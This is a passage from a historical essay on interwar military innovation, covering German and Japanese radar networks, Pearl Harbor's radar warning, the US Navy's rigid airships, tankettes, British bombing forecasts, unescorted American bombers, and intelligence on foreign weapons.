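The Office of Net Assessment study attributes much of the delay to rivalry between the services. According to the study, the navy hid its air-warning radar until July 1938, when Hitler and Göring saw a demonstration. Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, was furious, but the navy replied that the radar was a naval weapon and that the Luftwaffe could invent its own. The Luftwaffe bought some sets anyway, and the navy spent the rest of the war trying to stop the manufacturer, GEMA, from supplying the Luftwaffe.

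Hepcke, by contrast, writes that at the end of 1936 Wolfgang Martini, a Luftwaffe colonel who later led its signals branch as a general, saw a prototype detect aircraft at 50 miles and ordered twelve. He says three Freyas took part in maneuvers the next autumn. If he is right, the Luftwaffe's signals officers knew about Freya more than a year before Göring did, and either could not tell him or could not interest him. Hepcke's account should be read with some caution, because he worked for a German aviation research institute during the war and often blames the Air Ministry. But he gives specific dates and orders, and the navy could have kept Freya secret from Göring without keeping it secret from everyone who worked for him.

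Secrecy also did harm inside the German navy. NavWeaps reports that only a few specialists knew what the new equipment on their ships was for. When the radar on the warship Graf Spee failed in the South Atlantic in October 1939, the crew had no manuals or circuit diagrams, and the repair took a week.

### A raid detected and a raid met

The Luftwaffe treated radar mainly as a way to use fewer ground observers, according to both the Pentagon study and Bournemouth University's *The German Capability*. In autumn 1939 the Luftwaffe was building a line of eight Freya radars and three naval gunnery radars along the coast. It connected them to the observers' telephone network, which was too slow and had too few lines. Each air district defended its own targets, and nobody combined the reports from different stations.

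German home defense also relied heavily on anti-aircraft guns. A gunner needs to know exactly where a bomber is once it comes within a few miles, and gains little from learning about it when it is still 70 miles away. Fighter pilots gain much more from that early warning, if someone on the ground guides them. Hepcke writes that German generals did not believe fighters could be guided this way until they had monitored British radar and captured the device that British fighters used to signal their positions.

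On 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war, British bombers attacked the naval port of Wilhelmshaven. German radar detected them, but the fighters there did not take off until the bombers were turning for home. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, attribute the delay to the lack of any liaison between the radar units, the fighter units and their commanders.

The defenders did much better on 18 December, when 24 Wellington bombers set out to attack German ships near Wilhelmshaven. A Freya that the Luftwaffe had placed on the island of Wangerooge in October detected them about 70 miles away, and a ground controller used its reports to direct fighters toward them. A direct flight over that distance at 200 miles an hour would have taken 21 minutes, but the bombers took longer because they detoured around the coastal defenses. The Bomber Command Museum's *Significant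 Operations* records that two turned back, 22 reached the target area, and 12 were lost with 57 men. Hepcke gives the German total of 15 shot down. The Office of Net Assessment study says only 10 of the 24 came home, probably because it counts the two that turned back among the losses.

This battle, over the Heligoland Bight, showed that Freya and German fighters could work together very well, but it was an easy test. One radar station reported one daylight raid to one controller, so nobody had to sort out conflicting reports. The bombers had no escort and no self-sealing fuel tanks.

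The British gave up bombing by day because of these losses (Rickard, 2007, *Battle of Heligoland Bight, 18 December 1939*). This made interception harder, because at night a fighter pilot needed much more exact directions than Freya could provide, and early models could not measure height at all.

### The Kammhuber Line

General Josef Kammhuber, who took over German night fighting in 1940, built a belt of control areas across the bombers' routes. The British called it the Kammhuber Line. In its developed form, each area had one Freya radar to find an approaching bomber and two Würzburg radars, one to follow the bomber and one to follow a German fighter. A controller watched both positions on a table and talked the pilot toward the target. In February 1942 fighters began to carry their own radar for the last part of the chase.

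This closed much of the gap, since the Germans could now do at night what the British had begun to do in 1941. But each area could direct only one fighter at a time. If an interception took ten minutes and a raid passed through three areas, the Germans could attempt 27 interceptions in 90 minutes. That would be a serious threat to 100 bombers, but on 30 May 1942 the British sent about 1,000 to Cologne in 90 minutes. Guided fighters would have met fewer than 3% of them.

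The air districts still had no shared picture of the aircraft in the sky. When observers reported engine noise, a controller might send up more fighters to investigate, and German planes and guns then fired on each other in the dark. Germany did not put its warning network, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944.

### Japan's radio fence

Japan also had good scientists. Yagi Hidetsugu had given his name to a compact directional aerial in 1926, and the British and Americans later used it in their airborne radars. In 1936 his colleague Okabe Kinjiro, at Osaka University, worked out a way to detect aircraft. The Army Air Forces' *A Short Survey of Japanese Radar* (1945) describes a transmitter that sent a continuous signal to a distant receiver. When an aircraft crossed the line between them, it reflected some of the signal along a slightly longer path, and the direct and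 reflected waves alternately strengthened and weakened each other.

Each time the reflected path grows or shrinks by one wavelength, the combined signal completes one cycle, or beat. If the wavelength is 5 meters and the path is growing by 20 meters a second, the operator hears four beats a second. The operator can tell from the beats that something is crossing the line, but not where. Okabe and his assistants tried hard to solve this problem but failed. The longest line the Japanese used ran more than 400 miles from Formosa (now Taiwan) to Shanghai, and a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would need two hours to fly its length.

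The method needed very little power, and it worked in mountains where pulsed radar did not. The army tried a five-watt version at Hankow in China in 1939 and set up its first warning system in 1941. According to the Pentagon study, there were 120 sets along the Sea of Japan, facing a possible attack by Soviet bombers. But the Japanese army had built a network around an effect that the British used at Daventry in 1935 only to get money for pulsed radar.

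The Japanese navy had experimented with radar too. It measured the distance to ships in Tokyo Bay at up to three miles, but found this unsatisfactory and stopped. Its officers worried that an enemy would detect a ship's radar signals before the radar found the enemy. They also had superb optical instruments and had trained hard to fight at night. In several battles of 1942, their lookouts spotted American ships before American radar operators identified the Japanese ones.

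### The mission to Germany

In 1940 a Japanese army commission spent several months in Germany and came back with reports that the British were building pulsed radar. The army began its own work on pulsed radar in 1941, and the navy sent a mission to Germany that January. In March British ships with radar surprised an Italian squadron at night off Cape Matapan in Greece and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers within minutes. The Japanese navy did not know that the British had also been reading coded messages, so it credited the victory entirely to radar. On 2 August it ordered a crash radar program.

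Once they started, Japanese engineers made quick progress in some areas. By that autumn the navy was making magnetrons, the tubes that produce very short radio waves, and the American survey judged its magnetron work only a few months behind that of the Americans. The navy developed its first large land-based warning set between April 1941 and March 1942 and eventually built about 80. The army built 60 copies of a mobile version of its own set, and the navy built about 2,000 search radars for aircraft. But even the best Japanese magnetrons for ships produced only about six kilowatts, and engineers could not make the powerful, accurate sets that guns and fighters needed.

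### Two armed services and two radar networks

The survey found "almost negligible liaison" between the Japanese army and navy, from research to operations. The army was responsible for warning the home islands of air raids. The navy built radar coverage that nearly duplicated the army's and used it almost entirely to alert its own bases. Manufacturers had to keep separate research, engineering and production sections for the two services inside the same factory.

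In August 1943 Japan's army and navy set up a joint committee that met every month, but it could not get them to agree on a device for recognizing friendly aircraft. Navy aircraft replied to radar signals between 145 and 155 megahertz, while the army's system sent signals at 184 megahertz and received replies at 175. Army operators therefore could not tell a Japanese naval aircraft from an American one, and naval operators had the same trouble with army aircraft.

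Japan often had an hour or more of warning before the American bombing raids of 1944 and 1945, enough for people to reach shelter. But controllers saw radar reports on one map and ground observers' reports on another, while a loudspeaker announced what the gun radars had found. The survey expressed doubt that anyone could combine the three sources during a large raid, and reported little sign of a method for guiding fighters into position.

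American investigators wrote the survey in Tokyo within three months of the surrender, largely from interviews. The Japanese were surprisingly helpful and explained that the emperor had told them to answer everything. The engineers had just lost a war and had reason to blame the generals and admirals, but the investigators could inspect the duplicated equipment themselves.

The survey is less reliable when it praises the United States for combining its army and navy research. The two American services also ran separate radar programs until 1940, and only partly combined their research after that.

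### The Opana station, 7 December 1941

Two US Navy radio engineers, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, found in 1922 that they might be able to detect ships by radio, but the navy did not follow it up. Work resumed at the Naval Research Laboratory in 1930 with little money. *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981) describes the laboratory's first test of pulses, in December 1934, when the target plane had to fly so close to be detected that a person could have seen or heard it sooner. The navy received its first production set in May 1940. By then the army had developed the SCR-270, a mobile radar that could detect aircraft more than 130 miles away.

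Six of these sets stood around the Hawaiian island of Oahu by December 1941. Spare parts were scarce, so most ran only from four to seven in the morning. On 7 December two privates at Opana, on the northern tip of the island, kept their set on after seven to practice. At 7:02 they detected a large group of aircraft to the north and telephoned the information center at Fort Shafter.

Most of the staff there had gone to breakfast. DeGering (2018) writes in *Radar Contact!* that the officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot who had been in the center only once before. A flight of American bombers was due from California that morning, and he assumed the radar had detected them. The operators at Opana had no way to tell friendly planes from hostile ones. Tyler told them not to worry about it. They tracked the Japanese aircraft until 7:40, and the attack on Pearl Harbor began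 about 15 minutes later.

The radar had given more than 50 minutes' warning, over twice the time the British squadron in the earlier example needed to reach 20,000 feet. But even if Tyler had raised the alarm, the army's fighters could not have taken off quickly because of its state of alert in Hawaii.

DeGering calls this a failure of organization more than of technology, and the timeline supports that. The Americans knew about the British system and were trying to copy it. The operations officer for Hawaii's fighters had just watched an air defense exercise on the mainland and returned on 4 December to start building a proper network. But five of the radars had been running since September, so the army had had about three months to train people to answer the telephone and pass on reports.

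### Rivalry, strategy or industry?

Ding and Dafoe offer a general reason why rivalry should hurt radar in particular. Radar is useful to every service, but a service that pays for it gets only some of the benefit, so each one spends too little. The German navy fits this well. It paid for an excellent air-warning set but used it only to protect its own shore bases and never fitted it to its ships.

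Rivalry between the services probably delayed German radar by a year or two and left Germany with fewer Freyas. It cannot explain why Germany had no filter room, because by the end of 1938 the Luftwaffe had its own sets and controlled the fighters, most of the guns and the observers. The navy could not have stopped it from linking them through a plotting room. Rivalry is a better explanation for Japan, where two services defended the same islands with equipment that could not work together. But the American army and navy also developed radar separately, and both had better sets than Japan by 1941.

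The Pentagon study largely blames offensive strategy: Germany and Japan planned to attack, so they neglected a device that seemed defensive. Both navies adopted radar when it helped them attack. Scharnhorst and Gneisenau used Seetakt to get through the Denmark Strait at night and to find convoys, and the Japanese changed their minds about radar after Matapan. However, a note in the study reports that David Evans and Mark Peattie, historians of the Japanese navy, considered this explanation possible but impossible to demonstrate. The Japanese army's 120 warning sets also count against it, because an army that cared only about attacking would not have built them.

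Leaders' attitudes mattered, but their scientific ignorance doesn't fully explain why Germany made less of radar. Hitler and Göring were scientifically illiterate, according to the study, yet Raeder backed radar after one demonstration, and the most damaging early refusal in Germany came from Runge, an expert radio engineer. Udet's indifference is easier to understand if nobody in his service had a plan that required radar.

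Japan's industrial limits were severe. By one estimate, it had 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that Americans thought a full radar program needed, and dividing them between the army and navy made the shortage worse. These limits explain why Japanese sets were poor in 1944. They explain much less about the earlier failures, because Chain Home was itself crude and none of these countries was short of the telephones, maps and trained clerks it relied on.

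Unlike Germany and Japan, Britain already had an organization that guided fighters from the ground and badly needed earlier reports of incoming aircraft. Strategy partly explains this difference. The British had been practicing defense against bombers since the 1920s, while the Luftwaffe left home defense largely to its anti-aircraft gunners.

### Was it reasonable to neglect early warning?

A country that expects to win quickly has less reason to spend money on defending its cities. Germany's expectation of a quick victory looked sound for a while, since it defeated France without using radar and British bombers did fairly little damage to German cities before 1942. If engineers were scarce, it made sense to have many of them work on radios for tanks and aircraft.

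That argument justifies buying few radars, but not using them badly. Britain had placed about £10 million of radar contracts by September 1939, not much more than the price of one new battleship. Germany already had the sets and a telephone network, so adding filter rooms and exercises with fighters would have cost far less. Suppose the damage to Germany from being unprepared for a long bombing campaign would have been only 20 times the cost of these preparations. The threshold in the earlier formula is then 1/21, or about 5 percent. Doing nothing would have been right only if the staff was more than 95 percent sure of a short war, and nobody could reasonably have been that sure after Britain refused to make peace in the summer of 1940.

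Japan had less reason than Germany to develop radar for home defense, because in the 1930s no American bomber could reach Japan from an American base. The Soviet air force was the nearest serious threat, and the Japanese army did build a primitive warning line against it.

The Japanese navy had no such excuse for not having radar on its carriers. It expected to send them within range of American carriers, and it knew that the side that struck first might win outright, so even a few minutes' warning would have been valuable. The fear of giving away a ship's position was a good reason to switch radar off at times, but not to go without it. After the order of August 1941, the navy took about ten months to get its first sets to sea, on two battleships that sailed for the Aleutian Islands. If it had started a year earlier, the carriers at Midway might have had radar too, although the poor radios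 in their fighters would have limited its use.

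## Bets that failed: airships, tankettes and the unstoppable bomber

The armed services that adopted tanks, carriers and radar also backed rigid airships, tankettes and bombers that were supposed to need no escort. Anyone who studied only the first three, which all turned out to matter a great deal, might conclude that adopting a new weapon early is worthwhile. War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation* points out that for every successful innovation, many ideas and prototypes come to nothing.

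Being right about one technology did not make a person a good judge of others. Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer note in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* that Liddell Hart saw the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines in 1925 but overestimated poison gas.

These three failures can show what the services knew when they committed to each weapon, and how long they took to stop after the evidence went against it. The cases were chosen with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often new weapons disappoint.

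### Airships as scouts for the Pacific

A rigid airship had a metal frame covered in fabric, with separate bags of lifting gas inside. Germany used these airships to scout over the North Sea in the First World War. In April 1919 Admiral Sims, who soon afterward took charge of the Naval War College, predicted that every first-rate navy would have rigid airships, according to ZRS the Movie's *The US Navy and the Rigid Airship*. Pennoyer (1922) wrote in *Rigid Airships in the United States Navy* that they would "undoubtedly" join the American fleet in the near future.

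In a war with Japan, the US Navy would have to search millions of square miles of ocean for enemy ships. It had too few cruisers for this, and seaplanes had too little range. An airship could cruise for days, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday Gasbags and Hookers* (2009) explains.

Suppose a cruiser searches at 25 miles an hour and its lookouts can see 15 miles to each side. It covers 30 × 25 = 750 square miles an hour. An airship flying at 70 miles an hour, with lookouts who can see 25 miles to each side, covers 50 × 70 = 3,500 square miles an hour. If the airship also keeps a plane 50 miles out on each side, and each pilot can see 25 miles, together they search a strip 150 miles wide. They then cover 10,500 square miles an hour, the same area as 14 cruisers.

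The US Navy ordered two rigid airships, Akron and Macon, in 1928. Akron cost about $5.4 million and Macon about $2.5 million, while a 1929 law allowed up to $17 million for each new cruiser. In 1930, before either airship had flown, David Ingalls, the navy's assistant secretary for aeronautics, called the military future of the rigid airship "assured" in a speech reprinted in ZRS the Movie's *The US Navy ZRS Program*.

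Each airship was 785 feet long, with a hangar in its belly for four or five small fighters. To launch a plane, the crew lowered it on a trapeze through a door, and the pilot released the hook above the upper wing and dropped away. To return, the pilot flew up from below at almost the same speed as the airship and hooked onto the trapeze, and the crew hoisted the plane inside. This worked so well that Macon's crew often replaced the planes' wheels with extra fuel tanks.

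### Akron, Macon and the weather

In January 1932, before it carried any planes, the airship Akron searched the Atlantic for a group of destroyers. The destroyers' crews saw the airship on the first day, but its crew did not see them until the next. Still, Akron had flown more than 3,000 miles, which no military airplane of the time could have done.

Macon joined the fleet in the Pacific late in 1933. In exercises, fleet commanders often sent it to scout close to enemy ships, and umpires ruled several times that guns or fighters had shot it down. Macon's officers came to think that its planes should do the searching while the airship stayed out of sight. In July 1934 its new captain, Herbert Wiley, used this method to find the cruiser carrying President Roosevelt across the Pacific. Some senior officers dismissed the flight as a stunt. ZRS the Movie's *Macon "Post-Mortem"* quotes the historian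 Richard Smith, who found no sign that anyone on the fleet's staffs was assigned to work out how to use the ship.

Storms and structural failures ended the program before anyone settled the question.

| Airship | Lost | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| R38, built in Britain for the US Navy | August 1921 | 44 | broke up in a turning trial |
| Shenandoah (American) | September 1925 | 14 | broke up in a storm |
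| R101 (British) | October 1930 | 48 | hit the ground in France and burned |
| Akron (American) | April 1933 | 73 | hit the sea in a storm |
| Macon (American) | February 1935 | 2 | lost its upper fin in a storm |

R101 was a civilian airship built to carry passengers and mail around the British Empire. It left for India with the air minister aboard, although it had not completed a full-speed trial since its builders lengthened it. After it crashed, the British government gave up on airships and scrapped R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer. Most of R101's victims died in burning hydrogen. The Americans could reasonably discount the disaster because their airships used helium, which does not burn, although they had already lost the helium-filled Shenandoah.

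Moffett, the head of the navy's aviation bureau and the airships' most powerful supporter, died when Akron crashed with hardly any life jackets aboard. Macon carried them, and almost everyone survived its crash. The navy had known for months that Macon's fin was damaged but had not finished repairing it, a failure that Warrior Maven's *USS Akron This Was America’s First Flying Aircraft Carrier* also mentions.

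In 1936 a committee of engineers recommended building more airships, but the navy built no more rigid ones. A new flying boat, the Catalina, had first flown a month after Macon sank. Each Catalina cost about $90,000, so the navy could have bought 27 for the price of Macon, and it could lose one without losing its whole scouting force.

The original gamble was reasonable on cost alone. If working airships would have saved the navy two cruisers, worth $34 million, the break-even chance of success under the earlier formula is 7.8/(7.8 + 34), or about 19 percent. That calculation leaves out the crews' lives, and 105 navy men died in the program. The navy had also already lost two of its first three rigid airships when it ordered Akron and Macon. It stopped soon after losing Macon, but it should have worked out a sensible use for the ship sooner and repaired the fin before flying it in bad weather.

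### Tankettes for small budgets

In 1925 Giffard Martel, a British officer, built a one-man tank at home, partly from car parts. By 1928 John Carden and Vivian Loyd had developed the idea into the Mark VI, a two-man vehicle with a Ford Model T engine, a machine gun and no turret. The British army bought several hundred, and other armies bought samples and designed their own versions.

| Vehicle | Country | Weight | Thickest armor | Number built |
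|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carden Loyd Mark VI | Britain | 1.5 tons | 9 mm | 450 |
| T-27 | Soviet Union | 2.7 tons | 10 mm | 2,540 |
| TK and TKS | Poland | 2.5 tons | 10 mm | 575 |
| L3 | Italy | 3.2 tons | 14 mm | 2,000–2,500 |
| Type 94 | Japan | 3.4 tons | 12 mm | 800 |

An army could buy several tankettes for the price of one proper tank, and a country with little heavy industry could make them. Tankettes could also use narrow mountain roads and weak bridges. Italy expected to fight in the Alps and in its African colonies, where its opponents had few anti-tank guns. Tankettes were a sensible purchase for patrols against lightly armed rebels.

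The tankette's main weakness, its thin armor, was clear from the start. German armor-piercing rifle bullets of the First World War could get through 9 mm of steel at short range, so a tankette was safe from rifle fire only if the enemy lacked such bullets or did not get close enough to use them.

Even the colonial case for tankettes soon looked weaker. In December 1935, at the Dembeguina Pass, Ethiopian soldiers trapped a column of Italian tankettes on a road and attacked at close range. The crews could not turn their guns far enough to defend themselves, and the Italians lost most of the column.

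In Spain, Italian L3 tankettes met Soviet T-26 tanks. The L3's machine guns could not damage a T-26, whose 45 mm gun could destroy an L3 from well beyond the machine guns' effective range. At Guadalajara in March 1937, Italian tankettes also got stuck in the mud, and the offensive failed.

Italy learned from this but reacted slowly. Its army asked for medium tanks, but wars in Ethiopia and Spain had used up money and equipment, and Fiat and Ansaldo had a near monopoly on making tanks. When Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, more than three years after Guadalajara, its forces in Libya had about 300 L3s and no medium tanks. Within a week, British tanks and armored cars destroyed a column with about a dozen L3s near the Egyptian border.

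Other armies fared better with tankettes. The Soviets stopped making the T-27 in 1933 and later used many for training and towing guns. Poland gave some of its tankettes a 20 mm gun, and one of these knocked out several German tanks from ambush in September 1939. The British developed the idea into a small open carrier for infantry weapons, and factories in Britain and its Dominions made tens of thousands. Japan used the Type 94 fairly successfully in China, against troops who had few anti-tank guns. The tankette was reasonable as a cheap vehicle, but Italy went to war against Britain with almost nothing heavier.

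### "The bomber will always get through"

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then in the cabinet, told Parliament that nothing could protect people from bombing. "The bomber will always get through," he said (Hansard, 1932). He argued, in part, that defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air around a town, often in cloud, and could find only an occasional bomber. He concluded that the only defense was to kill "more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

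Baldwin said "the bomber will always get through" in a debate about disarmament, as the introduction to his *The Air Threat* (1932) explains, but supporters of the bomber borrowed the phrase for their own purposes. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which both main parties accepted the claim. Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition argued that building more was pointless.

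The RAF also had its own reasons to promote bombing. Trenchard needed a mission that would stop the army and navy from taking back their aircraft, and according to Jordan, he feared that air defense would distract from his message about what bombers could do.

Baldwin's claim was reasonable in 1932, when nobody had radar. The defense system of 1940 made it wrong by day but not by night. The night raids of 1940 and 1941, known as the Blitz, were therefore a good test of the other half of the belief, that bombing would quickly break a nation.

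### Fifty casualties per ton

British planners tried to quantify that fear. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's 1950 official history *Problems of Social Policy*, traces their estimates to the German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters planners, counted 1,088 people killed or injured in sixteen night raids and estimated that 21 tons of bombs had caused these casualties. That is 52 casualties per ton, which they rounded to 50, a third of them deaths.

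The next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, shows how weak this figure was. Two raids caused more than 40 percent of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 casualties, and a rush into a shelter caused another 28. The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. With these corrections, the rate becomes (1,088 − 158)/24.5, or about 38 casualties per ton.

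The planners also assumed that each ton of bombs would cause the same number of casualties however long the attack went on. But people would leave a bombed city, so later tons would fall among fewer of them.

Estimates of the German threat kept growing. In 1924 the Air Staff expected 100 tons of bombs to fall on London on the first day and less after that. By 1937 it expected up to 644 tons a day. That year a government committee assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. This total of 1.8 million casualties is exactly what 600 tons a day would cause over 60 days at 50 casualties per ton.

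The table compares the forecasts with what happened, using another Titmuss chapter titled *Arithmetic of Stress* and the deaths listed in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50–72 | 15–20 |
| Bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
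| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | 43,685 in 1940 and 1941 |
| Houses destroyed | at least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |

Airminded's *Repost* (2008) calculates that the attack the planners feared would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz.

Part of the gap came from precautions that the forecasts had encouraged, such as shelters and evacuation. The planners had also assumed that Germany would attack cities at the start of the war, and it did not. But Titmuss thinks the gap was far too wide to be explained by technical reasons alone, and better figures were available. The raids of the First World War had caused only 16 casualties per ton across Britain as a whole, though London was more crowded than most of the country.

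In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, so the government's Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. By mid-1939 the Home Office had figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, which showed only 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether this information reached everyone who needed it.

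Predictions about morale were no better. In 1938 eighteen leading psychiatrists and other experts suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases in six months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the city's people had shown no marked increase in serious mental illness. There was no mass panic in Britain either.

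The forecasts led officials to prepare for the wrong problems. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms, but the government had made few plans for survivors who lost their homes. In London and other large cities, bombing drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed. The government could have foreseen more of this if it had paid for research on what explosive bombs do to buildings.

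For fifteen years the planners treated the number fifty, a guess based on sixteen raids, as a constant, and nobody had to defend it. By 1937 most senior officials in the civilian departments did not know where it came from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to challenge the Air Staff. Preparing for a terrible attack was still sensible, because being unprepared could have been disastrous.

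### American bombers without escorts

American airmen hoped to avoid attacking civilians directly. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that an industrial economy depended on a few key products, such as electricity or ball bearings. They taught that bombers could stop the enemy's war production by hitting the right factories precisely in daylight, and that heavily armed bombers in tight formation would defend themselves.

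When the B-17 prototype flew in 1935, it was fair to guess that fighters couldn't stop bombers. The plane's top speed was about 236 miles an hour, roughly the same as that of the US Army's newest fighter. American planners also doubted that anyone could build a fighter with a bomber's range that still fought well. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the Air Corps Tactical School, argued that fighters could stop bombers if ground observers told them where to go. He failed to persuade his colleagues and retired in 1937.

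By then new fighters were much faster than the B-17 prototype. The British losses near Wilhelmshaven in December 1939 were a further warning. American officers knew about them but blamed the British planes' poor guns and low altitude. The B-17 flew higher and carried more guns, so their explanation was plausible but needed testing.

The first American raids from Britain, in August 1942, were a weak test of the bombers' defenses because the targets were close and British fighters flew escort. The bomber crews also greatly overcounted the German fighters they shot down, since several gunners often fired at the same plane and each claimed it. This made those defenses look much better than they were.

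On 17 August 1943, 376 B-17s set out to bomb factories at Schweinfurt and Regensburg in Germany, beyond the range of their escorts. The Germans shot down 60 of them. On 14 October, 291 went back to Schweinfurt and 60 of those, or 21 percent, failed to return, with about 600 men aboard. A crew had to complete 25 missions before going home. Its chance of doing so would be about 28 percent (0.95²⁵) at a loss rate of 5 percent per mission, and about 0.3 percent at a loss rate of 21 percent.

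After October the Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers that far into Germany. They resumed the deep raids early in 1944 with long-range fighter escorts, especially P-51 Mustangs carrying extra fuel tanks, and these escorts destroyed much of the German fighter force. Bombers were useful in the end, but they needed the escorts that prewar planners had thought impractical.

### Gambles and protected beliefs

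The navy and the Soviets could both recover from their failed bets on airships and tankettes. Airship failures were hard to hide because the ships crashed. The navy had also bought only two large airships, and it kept its cruisers while it tried them. The Soviets risked more on tankettes but switched to better vehicles within a few years.

The beliefs about bombing were harder to test in peacetime, since no government could bomb a city to count the casualties. But the RAF could easily have checked much of its case by sending crews to find unfamiliar targets at night. It learned how bad crews were at this only in August 1941, when a civil servant compared 633 photographs with the crews' reports. Of the crews who said they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

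The Americans could have held exercises with modern fighters under ground control and started work on a long-range escort in case the bombers needed one. An escort program begun in 1940 would have cost little compared with a bomber fleet. Relying on bomber formations to defend themselves became a major failure of judgment between December 1939 and October 1943, when the deep raids went ahead despite growing evidence that they couldn't.

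## What intelligence services saw of foreign innovation

The British forecasts of bombing casualties depended partly on a guess about how many bombs the German air force could drop. Every military service had to make similar guesses about its rivals, using foreign journals, intercepted radio signals, a few spies and, above all, military attachés (officers at embassies who collected information openly). In principle, a service that had misjudged a new weapon could have corrected its view by watching a rival use it well.

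### Mahnken's nine cases

In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, used archives to study what US Army and Navy intelligence understood about nine innovations in Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941. Earlier writers had mostly called these organizations ineffective, but Mahnken found a mixed record, as *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) explains. The Americans learned some of Germany's most closely held secrets but did not understand its air doctrine or its missiles, and they did badly on Japan.

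Mahnken found that intelligence officers were more likely to follow established weapons than to look for new ones, and more likely to notice small improvements to weapons proven in war than ideas untested in combat. They also recognized foreign innovations more easily in fields their own service was exploring than in fields it had ignored or rejected. This is unfortunate because a service that has wrongly rejected a technology has the most to learn from a rival that adopted it.

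What intelligence services can learn about a foreign innovation also depends on how far it has progressed. *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, by Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker, divides military innovation into speculation, experimentation and implementation. Speculation appears in journals that anyone can buy, but most of the ideas in them are never implemented. Experiments reveal which ideas a military takes seriously, but they can be hidden, as Germany hid its tank school in Russia. Implementation produces new divisions and manuals, which are much harder to hide, but by the time they exist a rival may have only a few years to respond.

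Nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. A study of real innovations also leaves out most of the false alarms that the same officers had to sort through.

### British estimates of the German air force

*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010, first published in 1985) describes a different kind of failure in Britain, where estimates of German strength swung from complacency to alarm and partly back between 1933 and 1939. Wark divides these years into four phases. Until 1935, German secrecy made information scarce. The Air Ministry assumed that a people as thorough as the Germans would build their air force carefully, at about the pace the RAF would have chosen, so it underestimated how fast that force would grow. Wark calls 1935–36 a honeymoon, which gave way to growing pessimism. From autumn 1936 to autumn 1938, the intelligence staffs expected total war and saw mainly German strengths.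 In the last months before the war, they became more confident without good reason.

The forecast of 644 tons of bombs a day dates from the pessimistic phase. In May 1939 General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have had to carry out such an attack, held exercises to see whether it could. *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* reports that he found too few bombers, too little range and crews poorly trained to fly on instruments. A German staff paper that month added that terror attacks on London would hardly decide a war and would strengthen the British will to resist. German planners thus had a more realistic view of bombing London than the British did. Germany solved the range problem a year later by capturing airfields in France, so the British view of the threat was less accurate for 1938 than for 1940.

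Wark's publisher says these faulty estimates were crucial in shaping the policy of appeasement. But the estimates also tended to match what ministers already believed, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced policy. The Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small office that studied the German economy, gave early and ominous warnings of rearmament. These warnings frightened the government and strengthened the case for concessions to Hitler, though ministers could have taken them as a reason to rearm faster.

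### American attachés and German tanks

According to Koch's *The Role of US Army Attachés Between the World Wars* (1995), most of what the US Army knew about German, Italian and Japanese forces before December 1941 came from its attachés. Major Truman Smith became attaché in Berlin in August 1935 after two weeks of preparation, which consisted of a little instruction in codes and finance. Germany formed its first panzer divisions that October, and on the 15th he sent a report on German anti-tank units and tactics. Studies of the light tank company, the anti-tank battalion and the rifle regiment followed. By April 1938 he had sent two reports on the panzer division as a whole.

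The Germans were surprisingly open about their doctrine. In the autumn of 1937 the American *Infantry Journal* printed Guderian's *Armored Forces* (1937), which argued that no future war was conceivable without air and armored forces. Germany also let four American officers attend its staff college between 1935 and 1939, according to the foreword reprinted in Lone Sentry's *WW2 German Tactical Doctrine*.

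Koch found that the attachés' reports were surprisingly accurate about things that could be counted, such as the men in a regiment or the details of a new gun. Reports about politics and intentions were often badly wrong. In 1934 the attaché in Berlin announced that the monarchy was about to return under Field Marshal Ludendorff. Smith made a similar mistake in *Report by the Military Attaché in Germany* (1939). On 26 February he saw "practically no chance" of German aggression for the rest of the year, even though he had spoken to at least five important officers who had heard Hitler discuss foreign policy that week. German troops occupied Prague 17 days later.

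Even the accurate reports had few readers. The army's branches could borrow them, but most stayed in the files in Washington. The War Plans Division found them too narrow to be useful, and ambitious officers avoided intelligence work because it did not lead to promotion. Koch sees no evidence that attachés' reports influenced American weapons or strategic planning before the war. Mahnken partly disagrees. He argues that information from Germany and Britain helped shape the doctrine and organization of American tank forces.

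Both can be right if the reports affected how the army built its armored divisions but not when. The United States created its Armored Force in July 1940, almost five years after Smith began reporting and only weeks after France fell, so ignorance of the panzer divisions cannot explain the delay. Army intelligence also worked faster once it had a war to describe. The Military Intelligence Division's first special bulletin on the German campaign in Poland is dated 6 October 1939, the day the last large Polish force surrendered. The Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), the manual based on the staff college reports, came out a year after the United States entered the war.

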